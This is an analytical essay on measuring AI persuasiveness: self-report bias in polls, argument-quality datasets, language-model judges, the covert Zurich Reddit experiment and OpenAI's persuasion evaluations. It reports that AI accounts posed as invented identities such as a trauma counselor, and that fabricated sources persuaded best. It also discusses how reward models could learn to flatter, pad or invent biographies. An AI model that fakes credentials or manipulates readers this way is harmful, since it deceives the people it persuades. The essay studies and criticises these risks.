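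Few of those voters can have come to like Moore more because of the allegations. Graham and Coppock attribute such answers largely to response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. Moore's supporters wanted to say that they still supported him, and they had no other way to say so in the poll. Supporters usually report becoming more supportive, and opponents more opposed (Barari et al., 2023).

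Graham and Coppock checked self-reports against real effects by using information that participants were unlikely to know already. In one test, people read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some participants said directly whether the accusation made them less likely to support him. Others were in a randomized experiment, where only half read about the accusation before rating their support for him on a seven-point scale. Everyone in the experiment then imagined how they would have answered if they had been in the other half, a way of asking that the researchers call the counterfactual format.

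| | Said the accusation made them less likely to support him | Effect in the experiment | Effect people imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Republicans | 24% | −2.01 | −1.07 |

In the experiment, Cornish lost support among Republicans, although answers to the direct question suggested that he had kept most of them and lost Democrats. Democrats had hardly any support to withdraw, but they used the question to express their disapproval.

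Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question gave the wrong direction of change in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. *Errata*, a later set of corrections, amends some other figures in the paper but confirms both counts. Twelve errors is about what random guessing would produce, and many of the real effects were so close to zero that even the experiment may have got their direction wrong by chance. The counterfactual format also has an advantage, because each participant's first answer is used to calculate both the imagined effect and the experimental one.

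Better evidence for response substitution comes from changing the order of questions. Some participants stated their level of support before saying whether the information had changed it. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to report any change than participants who read the same information but were asked only the direct question. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax cuts, 70% of Republicans asked only the direct question said the list made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who had already stated their support. In the experiment, the list had no clear effect on support in either party.

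If similar people judge two messages for the same claim, this bias may raise both scores equally and leave the ranking intact, just as smokers who are ready to quit may raise the ratings of every advert. The bias won't cancel out if one message pleases supporters more than the other. Suppose 60 of 100 readers already agree with a claim. Message A flatters them, and 50 say it made them more supportive, though nobody's view has changed. Message B persuades 15 of the 40 opponents, who all report the change, and 20 supporters report a change that didn't happen. Self-reports favour A by 50 to 35, even though only B changed anyone's mind.

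### Persuaders who admit doubt

Asking for opinions before and after a message avoids response substitution. Hagmann and Loewenstein (2018), in *Persuasion with Motivated Beliefs*, did this in an economics experiment that gives some evidence about confidence. They asked people to estimate figures connected with divisive issues, such as the percentage of women who regret having an abortion. Each figure has a correct answer, so the researchers could pay for accuracy, which gave participants a reason to report what they believed rather than what they thought the researchers wanted.

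The experiment is based on the idea that people become defensive before they hear a challenge to a cherished belief. In the researchers' model, a listener's new belief is a weighted average of their old belief, with weight D, and the belief an open-minded listener would reach, with weight 1 − D. Suppose a confident argument would move an open-minded listener 20 points, and admitting doubt would reduce this to 16. If a committed listener has a D of 0.5 with the confident speaker and 0.2 with the doubtful one, the confident speaker moves them 10 points and the doubtful one 12.8. A listener with nothing to defend has a D of zero in both cases, so admitting doubt only weakens the argument.

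In the experiment, 402 people wrote arguments for raising or lowering an estimate. Another 606 gave their own estimates, read one argument and could then revise. Where possible, the researchers gave these readers a topic on which they held a strong view. One randomly chosen group of readers first saw a statement in which the writer said they could see why someone might give a higher or lower estimate, and that they were "not completely convinced" their own was right. Among readers with strong views, those who saw this statement moved about 17.6 points towards the writer's position, compared with 13.0 for those who saw only the argument (p = .025). Readers without strong views moved less if they saw the statement, about 12.3 points compared with 19.5, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all readers, those who saw the statement moved 2.4 points more, a difference the researchers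 could not distinguish from zero.

The experiment compared a statement admitting doubt with no such statement. Nobody read a statement of extreme confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence itself puts people off. In the statement, the writer also acknowledged other views and said they had thought carefully, and either of those could have made readers less defensive.

A separate group of 319 judges rated each argument's persuasiveness from 0 to 100, and Hagmann and Loewenstein picked a highly rated argument for each topic and direction to use in every condition. But the judges saw the arguments without the statement of doubt. The experiment therefore shows that doubt can change more minds among committed listeners, but not whether it would have raised or lowered the ratings. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* reports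 that readers judged arguments by intellectually humble people more persuasive, which hints that ratings don't always reward confidence. However, humility in that study is a trait of the writer, and a humble person can write a confident argument.

The judges' scores were associated with belief change in one group, the writers. After writing, people whose arguments scored 90 moved their own estimates about 2.4 points in the direction they had argued, while those who scored 10 moved 2.3 points the other way. Writing a good argument may have convinced the high scorers. The scores may also have reflected how much the writers already knew or believed, which would make the high scorers readier to move further.

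### What a reward model would learn from forecasts or self-reports

A reward model trained on many people's forecasts learns to predict something close to the crowd's average forecast for each message. Averaging largely cancels the forecasters' separate errors, so the model could choose messages better than any one of them, but it also gives the errors they share more influence. As an invented example, suppose each forecaster's predictions correlate 0.06 with true effects and 0.3 with polished wording, and any two forecasters' predictions correlate 0.2 with each other. Averaging a large crowd multiplies the first two correlations by about 2.2, to 0.13 and 0.67. Selecting the best of twelve messages with that average would raise polish by 1.1 standard deviations and true effect by 0.22. Adding more forecasts would not change the ratio between the two gains.

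The kind of mistake forecasters make also matters. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, practitioners were better at predicting which interventions would perform best, and academics at predicting which would perform worst. The reward model must recognise the best messages if a developer uses it for best-of-n selection, and the worst if the developer uses it to remove failures from a fine-tuning set.

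A model trained on self-reports of persuasion may learn to please people who already agree. If the training data cover many claims, messages for popular claims will collect more reports of persuasion because more of their readers are supporters, and the reward model may learn to score the position rather than the argument. Comparing messages only within the same claim, with readers assigned at random, would remove that bias but not the advantage of flattering supporters. Developers can avoid the problem by asking readers how much they agree before and after the message, rather than whether it changed their minds. Where asking beforehand is impossible, the counterfactual format adds only one question, though in 6 of Graham and Coppock's 20 comparisons people's guesses still differed significantly from the experimental effect.

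Labels based on real belief change would not be enough to teach a model when to admit doubt. In Hagmann and Loewenstein's experiment, the same admission of doubt seemed to increase persuasion among committed listeners and reduce it among the others, so a reward model given only the text would learn an average effect close to zero. It would also need the reader's prior opinion as an input.

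## Four collections of arguments, labelled by rating or by changed minds

Training a reward model for persuasion requires many arguments that people have already labelled as stronger or weaker, and researchers have published several such collections. In two of the best known, UKPConvArg1 and IBM's argument-quality data, the labels come from ratings. In two others, from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and from Anthropic, the labels are based on whether people changed their own opinions. Comparing the four should give some idea of what a reward model would learn from each kind of label.

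### Who decided which argument was better

In 2016, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt released UKPConvArg1, a collection of 1,052 short arguments from online debate sites on 16 topics, such as school uniforms and whether television is better than books. For each pair of arguments on the same side, five crowd workers chose the more convincing one and explained their choices in writing. A filtered version, which leaves out ties, has 11,650 pairs.

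For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019), IBM collected new arguments instead of taking them from websites. Debate-club members and other volunteers wrote more than 6,000 arguments of 8 to 36 words on 11 topics. Crowd workers then said which argument in each of about 14,000 pairs most people would prefer, so the labels are predictions of other people's preferences. Each label is based on an average of 16 valid answers. When crowd workers judged 500 of the pairs again a few months later, the share of votes for each argument had a correlation of 0.81 with the original share.

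On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains what changed. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) matched each line of argument that won a delta with the one in the same discussion that used the most similar words but won none. This gave them 4,263 pairs, each labelled by one person.

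A delta is a self-report, not a before-and-after measurement, and a poster whose view has changed only slightly may not award one. It is probably more trustworthy than the poll answers that Graham and Coppock criticised, because the poster has publicly defended the opposite view and has to explain the change. Timing also affects who wins a delta. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to win one as the tenth. But predicting the winner from order of arrival alone was correct in only 54% of the matched pairs, so timing can't explain much of the difference between winning and losing arguments.

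Anthropic measured opinion directly, asking three readers of each argument for their support on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after reading.

| Collection | What people decided | People per label | Length of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | Which of two arguments is more convincing | 5 | Varies widely |
| IBM | Which of two arguments most people would prefer | About 16 | 8–36 words |
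| ChangeMyView | Whether a reply changed their own view | 1 | At least 50 words |
| Anthropic | How far they support a claim, before and after reading | 3 per argument | About 250 words |

### Scoring all four in the same way

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, scored the arguments in all four collections on the same 15 rhetorical dimensions. Each dimension is the average of a few simpler measures, 55 in total, most of which count words and phrases from fixed lists. The evidence dimension counts numbers, sources and named people or organisations. Logic and cohesion counts expressions such as "because", "implies" and "however". For most of these measures the score is

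1 − e^(−r/2)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches give a score of 0.63 and four give 0.86, so an argument gains less and less from repeating the same device.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each collection. This finds the weights w that best predict the label from the 15 scores x:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅

Here p is the probability that the argument wins or persuades, b is a constant, and each score is in standard deviations. For the UKPConvArg1 and IBM pairs, each x is the difference between the two arguments' scores. A weight of 0.49 on a dimension means that an argument one standard deviation ahead on that dimension, and tied on the others, wins 62% of the time instead of 50%.

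The index measures only wording. An invented statistic gets the same evidence score as a real one, and "therefore" counts as logic even when the conclusion doesn't follow. Still, most of the dimensions seem to measure the wording they are supposed to. Gong and colleagues paired high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones and asked a person who couldn't see the scores which text showed more of the quality being measured. The person agreed with the index in 86% of comparisons, but in only 65% for specificity.

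Gong and colleagues describe the IBM labels as expert ratings and credit them to *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), but the number of pairs and the list of topics match the crowd-labelled pairs of Toledo and colleagues. The 2019 paper presents a later set of 30,000 individually rated arguments. The 3,882 items from Anthropic each appear to be one reader's response to an argument. Three human writers and five models with four prompts each, writing for 56 claims, produce 1,288 arguments, and three readers for each make 3,864 responses, which is close to that number. Gong and colleagues removed readers who had started at either end of the scale, then counted a response as persuasion if support rose by more than 1 point.

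### Which features go with which label

The table gives the weights for seven of the 15 dimensions. An asterisk marks those that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Dimension | UKPConvArg1 | IBM | ChangeMyView | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49* | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Evidence | 0.49* | 0.14* | 0.15* | −0.03 |
| Style (length, punctuation, rare words) | 0.26* | 0.04 | 0.09* | −0.04 |
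| Emotional language | 0.26* | 0.22* | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Engagement (personal pronouns, questions, imagery) | −0.14* | −0.27* | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Authority and credibility | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Propaganda (loaded words, name-calling, slogans) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.12* |

In UKPConvArg1, no dimension has a larger weight than logic and cohesion, but in the other three collections its weight is indistinguishable from zero. Evidence has a positive weight in every collection except Anthropic's. The index as a whole is also much less predictive outside UKPConvArg1. Its pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't improve prediction and 1 if prediction is perfect, is 0.178 for UKPConvArg1, 0.030 for IBM, 0.014 for ChangeMyView and 0.009 for Anthropic.

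Only the weights for emotional language and engagement clearly divide the collections by type of label. Emotional language helps an argument in both collections of ratings and makes no detectable difference in the other two. Noisy labels don't fully explain this, because the ChangeMyView data were good enough to detect an effect of evidence. There is also some independent support. Tan and colleagues found that replies that won deltas used calmer words than their matched rivals, even when the researchers cut both to the same length. In Anthropic's experiment, emotional and rhetorical appeals worked less well than logical reasoning and evidence.

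Still, the pattern is based on two collections of each type, and emotional language includes emotions as different as anger, fear and cheerfulness. Its weight also varies by topic within the IBM data, from 0.53 for arguments about selling violent video games to −0.33 for arguments about vegetarianism.

Gong and colleagues single out authority and credibility, which has its largest weight in Anthropic's data. The effect there is small and uncertain. One more standard deviation of authority would raise the share of readers persuaded from about 33% to 35%, and the 95% interval for the effect just includes zero. Phrases such as "according to" and the names of organisations count towards both authority and evidence, so the regression may have divided one weak effect arbitrarily between the two. The negative weight for propaganda is more certain.

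If citing authorities does help, invented authorities may help too. One of Anthropic's four prompts allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and the arguments written with that prompt changed opinions the most. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to favour fabricated sources, since readers would not check them and the training method has no step for doing so.

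### Length

Length accounts for much of style's contribution in UKPConvArg1. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the 55-measure model one at a time and recorded its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the length measure lowered AUC from 0.858 to 0.830, and removing the whole style dimension lowered it no further. Removing all the measures of logic and cohesion, or all those of evidence, changed it by less than 0.001.

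Logic and evidence may still influence the crowd's choices despite this, because when one measure is removed, others that overlap with it can compensate. But this does make the weight of 0.49 for logic and cohesion harder to interpret. Longer arguments have more room for connectives and repeated terms, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and the 15-dimension model has no separate term to account for length.

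Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, found almost by accident that length predicts convincingness scores. They were testing metric entropy, which is a measure of how random a text's characters are, divided by the text's length. Its rank correlation with the scores of UKPConvArg1 arguments was 0.422, but the randomness measure alone reached only 0.227. They then tried length alone, which reached 0.425. The two trained models that the Darmstadt researchers had published with the data, one of which used a large set of hand-made features, reached 0.402 and 0.354.

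In the same paper, Potash and colleagues also scored each argument by its similarity to Wikipedia articles, hoping to capture factual support, and chose the higher-scoring argument in each pair. This was right 76% of the time. But 38,000 randomly chosen articles worked as well as 30 picked for their relevance to the topics. The score adds up a contribution from every word, so longer arguments tend to score higher, and it may have been measuring length instead of factual support. A developer could easily make the same mistake with a reward model that seems to reward factual support.

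The crowd workers had a good reason for preferring long arguments. In *What makes a convincing argument?*, Habernal and Gurevych analysed 26,000 of the workers' written explanations. According to Potash and colleagues' summary, most explanations praised the winning argument for having more information, facts, examples or reasons. A 20-word argument can't contain many of these. The winning arguments may therefore have been longer because they contained more of what should persuade people. But if padding is easier to produce than information, a model trained on the workers' choices may learn to pad.

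Toledo and colleagues at IBM tried to remove length as a factor by capping every argument at 36 words and having crowd workers compare only arguments whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. A rule that always picks the longer argument matched the crowd's choice in 76% of UKPConvArg1 pairs and 55% of the IBM pairs. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the crowd's choices, scored 83% and 80%. BERT therefore predicted crowd choices almost as well when lengths were nearly equal, but it had to use something other than length.

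Length also predicts deltas, which makes these results a weaker argument against ratings. Among the ChangeMyView pairs, the longer opening reply won the delta 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues counted everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, the challenger who wrote more won 66% of the time. Under the conversion used for health campaigns, the 76% success rate for the crowd's choices corresponds to a correlation with length of about 0.73, and the 60% rate for deltas to about 0.31. The real gap may be narrower, because leaving out ties inflates the UKPConvArg1 figure and relying on one poster's erratic verdict lowers the delta figure.

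As with the crowd, length may be a proxy for content. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, replies with more links to outside sources were still more likely to have won. They make no causal claims about any of these features. Anthropic's data can't show whether length itself persuades either, because almost all the arguments are about 250 words long.

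### Language models as judges

Asking an existing language model to judge arguments would be cheaper than collecting new labels. Gong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using a short prompt and no training examples. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy with that of the 55-measure index and of a crude rule for each collection. The crude-rule results for the first three collections come from other researchers' tests on somewhat different selections, so small differences mean little.

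| Collection | GPT-4o | Persuasion Index | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | 85.5% | 77.5% | 76% (pick the longer) |
| IBM | 65.0% | 59.0% | 55% (pick the longer) |
| ChangeMyView | 52.8% | 58.5% | 60% (pick the longer of a pair) |
| Anthropic | 32.8% | 53.3% | 67% (always answer "not persuaded") |

GPT-4o agreed with the crowd's judgments on UKPConvArg1 better than anything else Gong and colleagues tested. On Anthropic's data it did far worse than random guessing, because it labelled about 99% of the arguments persuasive when only a third of the readers had changed their views enough to count as persuaded. Like the forecasting rule that interventions have no effect, a judge that gives nearly every argument the same label gives a trainer almost no basis for choosing between them.

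But GPT-4o had an easier task with the crowd's choices in UKPConvArg1 and IBM, where it was given two arguments and picked one. For ChangeMyView and Anthropic, it was given a single argument and answered yes or no, so it had to guess the researchers' threshold. A judge that sets the threshold too low may still rank arguments correctly. GPT-4o also had no information about the readers. If an argument moves one reader in three by more than a point, the correct answer is "yes" for that reader and "no" for the other two, but GPT-4o had to give the same answer for all three. For a judge given only the text, always answering "no" may be close to the best possible strategy, even though it doesn't show which argument is better.

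Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 using a different method. Its researchers had models imitate the human study by reading arguments and reporting how their support for the claim changed. The models' scores "did not correlate well with human judgments". The researchers suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

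The judge's apparent failure may be partly due to noise in the human data. Under the spreads assumed earlier for true effects and individual changes, the average shift among three readers has a correlation of only 0.09 with an argument's true effect, so even a perfect judge would seem to fail if Anthropic compared the scores argument by argument. Both Anthropic's result and Gong and colleagues' come from 2024 models, and newer ones may judge better. Testing that would require more readers per argument.

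Reward models trained on crowd choices can also err by giving polish more weight than their raters do. Toledo and colleagues looked at the pairs where BERT was most confidently wrong and found that it tended to fail when a persuasive argument was badly written. In one pair about banning fossil fuels, the crowd preferred an argument about acid rain with several spelling mistakes, while BERT scored a tidier argument about making room in the market for alternative energy higher. Good arguments are usually better spelled than bad ones, so BERT had learned a rule that works on average, but it applied the rule more rigidly than the crowd did.

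### How much of this is due to the labels?

The IBM data are the main reason not to conclude that logical connectives and length go with higher crowd ratings but not with real changes of mind. The IBM labels are also crowd judgements, yet logic and cohesion has almost no weight in predicting them, and the index predicts them little better than it predicts deltas. If crowd raters in general rewarded connectives, the effect should have appeared in both crowd-rated collections.

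Part of the difference between IBM and UKPConvArg1 probably comes from how the researchers prepared the pairs. Gong and colleagues used the UKPConvArg1 pairs without ties but appear to have used all 14,000 IBM pairs, including those on which the crowd split almost evenly and no judge can do well. When Toledo and colleagues kept only the 9,100 pairs on which at least 70% of the workers agreed, BERT's accuracy came within three points of its score on UKPConvArg1.

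The weights also vary by topic. Even within UKPConvArg1, where the type of label never changes, the weight for evidence reaches 1.48 in arguments about banning plastic water bottles, three times its overall value. The weight for references to future gains and losses is 0.75 in the debate over whether a bad father is better than none, but −0.60 in the one over who founded Singapore. Some of this variation must be chance, since each topic has far fewer pairs than the whole collection. But Anthropic's claims concern unfamiliar policy questions, such as rules for space exploration, and a reader with no settled view on those may respond to a cited expert differently from someone arguing about evolution.

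The readers differ too. UKPConvArg1's were paid workers who took no part in the debates and compared arguments for a side they may have already agreed with. ChangeMyView posters read arguments against a view they held and had asked others to challenge.

Noise is the most serious problem because it affects the collections so unequally. With the same assumed spreads, one reader's change of opinion correlates about 0.05 with an argument's true effect. A feature that correlated 0.5 with true effects would be very valuable to a persuader, but it would correlate only 0.025 with single readers' labels. Gong and colleagues used 3,105 responses for fitting, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.018, so their analysis would miss such a feature more often than not. The zeros in the Anthropic column of the weights table are therefore weak evidence that belief change does not depend on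 logic, evidence or emotion.

A fairer comparison would use the same arguments for both measures, asking some people which of two arguments is more convincing and measuring how much each argument changes other people's beliefs. None of the four collections has both kinds of label for the same arguments. ChangeMyView comes closest to making this possible, since researchers can ask crowd workers to compare replies that have already won or failed to win a delta.

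## ChangeMyView: replies that raters prefer and replies that changed a mind

For *I understand your perspective*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska of the University of Stuttgart asked crowdworkers to judge ChangeMyView replies that had already won a delta. They took 100 posts on social and political topics, all from before 2016, and paired a delta-winning human reply to each post with a reply written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. They told the model that it had one chance to change the poster's view but gave it no advice on how to persuade.

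Three crowdworkers saw each post with its two replies in random order. They said whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then picked the reply more likely to change the poster's view. The majority picked the model's reply in 83 of the 100 cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, compared with 0.188 among the crowdworkers who ranked debaters, and any two raters made the same choice about 94% of the time. The qualities they liked in the model's replies must have been easy to see, so a reward model would probably learn them quickly.

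### More reassurance, less information

Dönmez and Falenska also used automatic classifiers to score thousands of replies on nine "social dimensions", such as sharing knowledge, offering support or showing trust in the other person's judgement, with an adjustment for length. Human replies that won a delta had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than other human replies, and 58% higher odds of conveying similarity (shared interests or outlooks).

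Compared with the delta winners, replies by GPT-3.5-turbo and two other models had 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge, 39% lower odds of conveying similarity, and about six and a half times the odds of offering support. Nearly all the model replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", while trust was the second rarest dimension among delta winners.

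The raters' choices don't establish that raters reward reassurance while posters reward information. All 100 model replies in the rating test expressed trust, and half also conveyed knowledge. Half of the human replies expressed trust and the other half conveyed knowledge. If raters preferred the model's replies because they expressed trust, the model's lead should have been smaller when the human reply expressed it too. The lead was about the same in all four combinations, although with 25 posts in each, only a large difference would have been detectable.

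Replies are more likely to win a delta if they answer knowledge with knowledge or similarity with similarity, and GPT-3.5-turbo did both more often than the delta winners did.

The way the researchers collected the human replies may have put those replies at a disadvantage. A poster can award a delta after several exchanges, so Dönmez and Falenska counted all of the winner's earlier comments in that thread as delta-winning. Some raters may therefore have compared one comment from a longer conversation with a self-contained essay. The researchers included replies of varying lengths but did not match lengths within each pair, and length alone predicts many crowd choices in other collections.

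### Raters' own agreement

Raters tended to pick the reply they agreed with. The table shows how the 100 cases divide.

| Raters agreed with | Cases | Picked the human reply | Picked the model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both replies or neither | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| Only the human reply | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the model's reply | 33 | 2 | 31 |

When raters agreed with only one reply, they picked it in 37 of 42 cases. Majorities agreed with 92 of the model's replies and 66 of the human ones. A model trained on such choices could therefore learn to make arguments that few readers would object to.

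But agreement seems to account for only a small part of the 83%. If the 42 one-sided cases had split evenly between human and model, and raters had chosen at the same rates within each row, the model would still have won about 76 of the 100. The true influence of agreement could be larger, because a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how strongly raters agreed. In almost all of the other 58 cases, they agreed with both replies but may have agreed with one much more strongly. Raters may also have agreed with some replies because they found them convincing, rather than the reverse.

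The high rates of agreement also suggest that many raters were poor stand-ins for the posters, since someone who readily accepts most arguments against a post is not much like the person who wrote it. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge that raters "can only speculate" about what would persuade another person. An agreeable tone might still persuade committed posters. In Hagmann and Loewenstein's experiment, readers with strong views changed their views more when the writer first granted that others might see the matter differently.

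### Deltas won by AI

The posters never read GPT-3.5-turbo's replies, so nobody knows how many minds those replies would have changed. For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich got posters' own verdicts on AI replies by posting the replies on the forum. They used semi-automated accounts to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling the forum's users.

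The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on delta-winning comments. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and a language model judge picked one through a knockout tournament.

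| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% | 99 | 98 |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% | 98 | 96 |
| AI fine-tuned on delta winners | 9% | 5–14% | 88 | 75 |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% | | |

The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who gave it little thought. The percentiles are a tougher comparison because they rank each kind of AI reply against the success rates of individual users who had commented at least 30 times in a year, and against those of experts, who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began.

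The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them. If posters who stayed unconvinced were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the AI's success rate. Assuming the three groups were equal in size, counting every deleted post as a failure would lower the overall AI rate to about 6.6%, still more than twice the uncorrected human rate. Speed might also have helped, since the accounts typically replied within about 15 minutes and early replies win more deltas, but the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for timing.

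The result makes the Stuttgart raters' preference for GPT-3.5-turbo look more reasonable, because a weak reply can earn a delta. If half of human replies had a 1% chance of earning one and the other half had a 5% chance, most winners would come from the better half, but the winners' average chance would be only 4.3%, well below the rate for generic AI replies in Zurich. If one reply in ten had a 30% chance and the rest had none, every winner would be a 30% reply, and a rater who preferred a typical AI reply would usually be choosing the less persuasive one. The Stuttgart data can't distinguish these cases. The Zurich team also used newer models than GPT-3.5-turbo and posted only the best-judged of 16 drafts.

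Both signals can therefore favour AI replies over human ones. The Zurich experiment doesn't show whether they would also agree when comparing two competent AI replies. The judge's choices amount to best-of-n selection by rated persuasiveness, with a machine as rater. The researchers never posted randomly chosen drafts for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 17%, if any, is due to selection.

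The fine-tuned model's rate was about half that of the generic replies, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. This is not clear evidence against training on changed minds, because the generic replies came from a mix of three models, so fine-tuning was not the only difference. Fine-tuning also copies habits that had nothing to do with changing minds, in this case those of ordinary forum users. A fair test would compare the model with another copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on highly rated replies, which the researchers did not train.

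### Persuasion without consent

The moderators of ChangeMyView disclosed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. They called it unauthorized, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Posters had invited arguments but had not agreed to take part in research, and the forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts' false identities included a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter, a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault.

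Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. The university at first stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. It later promised to investigate and said the researchers had decided not to publish their results (statement quoted in Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

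The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Their scientific argument was that paid participants know someone is observing them and may behave differently. This limitation is real, but it doesn't explain why the accounts needed invented traumas. Researchers can also measure belief change in people who have agreed to take part, as both Anthropic and Hagmann and Loewenstein did, though with some loss of realism.

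The false identities also make the deltas harder to interpret, because a poster who awarded one to a supposed trauma counselor may have been deferring to experience that the model made up. A model rewarded for changing minds could learn to invent a biography for each argument, similar to the invented sources in Anthropic's experiment.

### OpenAI's test

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used the forum's data without experimenting on people who had not consented. This was possible because OpenAI's test never required a poster to read an AI reply. The September 2024 version of the *o1 System Card*, a safety report on OpenAI's first reasoning models, describes the test. OpenAI collected posts and "existing persuasive human responses" to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and used a rubric to grade the reply's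 persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI gathered 3,000 grades.

It reported each model's result as a percentile, which is the probability that evaluators rate a randomly chosen reply by the model above a randomly chosen human reply. In a second test, people saw two short political messages by different models and picked the more persuasive one.

| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | Wins against GPT-4o in the second test |
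|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 46.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 53.9% |

OpenAI took the similar order of models in the two tests as a sign that its measurements were robust. But both tests use ratings, so they could rank the models identically even if both sets of ratings had the same error in measuring what changes minds.

The December 2024 version of the *o1 System Card* put GPT-4o and the o1 models between the 80th and 90th percentiles, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave the same range for o3-mini. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of these models "medium" and used the phrase "clear superhuman performance" only for scores above the 95th percentile. By December, an updated GPT-4o beat o1-preview in the second test. OpenAI said the update took more user preference data into account, which hints that training on approval can raise rated persuasiveness.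 However, o1-preview had also changed slightly since September.

GPT-3.5's score is hard to reconcile with the Stuttgart result. Raters there preferred GPT-3.5-turbo to delta-winning replies 83% of the time, while OpenAI's evaluators rated GPT-3.5 level with the human replies. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* gives a lower figure for the same model, the 38th percentile. The treatment of ties may explain part of the spread. If evaluators used all five grades equally often, a model whose replies were as good as the human ones would tie 20% of the time. It would score 40% if ties counted as losses and 50% if they counted as half a win. The Stuttgart raters also saw the two replies side by side, which makes differences in tone and length more obvious.

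### What a high percentile means

A score in the 82nd percentile means that evaluators graded the model's reply above a human reply in 82% of random pairings. It does not mean that the model persuades better than 82% of Reddit users, because OpenAI compared replies rather than people and did not ask the posters whether the replies changed their minds.

The percentile also doesn't show how large the difference in ratings is. If 85% of human replies got a grade of 2 and the other 15% got a 4, a model whose replies all got a 3 would reach the 85th percentile without writing anything as good as the best human replies.

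A rating percentile implies a much smaller lead in belief change if ratings are only weakly related to effects. Assume that ratings and effects are jointly normal, with the same spreads for human and AI replies, and that the model's higher ratings predict its effects as well as ratings predict effects among ordinary messages. Then

effect percentile = Φ(r × Φ⁻¹(rating percentile))

where r is the message-level correlation, Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile on the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ converts it back. With the correlation of 0.25 estimated from health campaigns, the 82nd percentile in ratings becomes the 59th in effects. Even a score at OpenAI's superhuman threshold would become only the 66th. If evaluators were rewarding a feature with no influence on belief, such as a polite opening, the answer would be the 50th percentile in both cases.

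These figures show how little the rating can establish by itself. They aren't forecasts, and the Zurich deltas suggest that AI replies have a considerably larger advantage over casual human ones than they imply. That should trouble a developer who wants reassurance. OpenAI used scores below the 95th percentile as evidence that its models were not superhuman persuaders, but a model could change many minds with replies that evaluators find unremarkable.

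Inconsistent grading also makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose error-free grades would place a model's replies at the 96th percentile. If OpenAI compared single grades, and individual evaluators' errors had twice the variance of the replies' true quality, the model would score only about 85. A model that scores in the eighties could therefore already be above the threshold, even in rated persuasiveness.

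### Persuasion leaves the safety framework

OpenAI used these scores to apply its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would handle this risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework would prioritise risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

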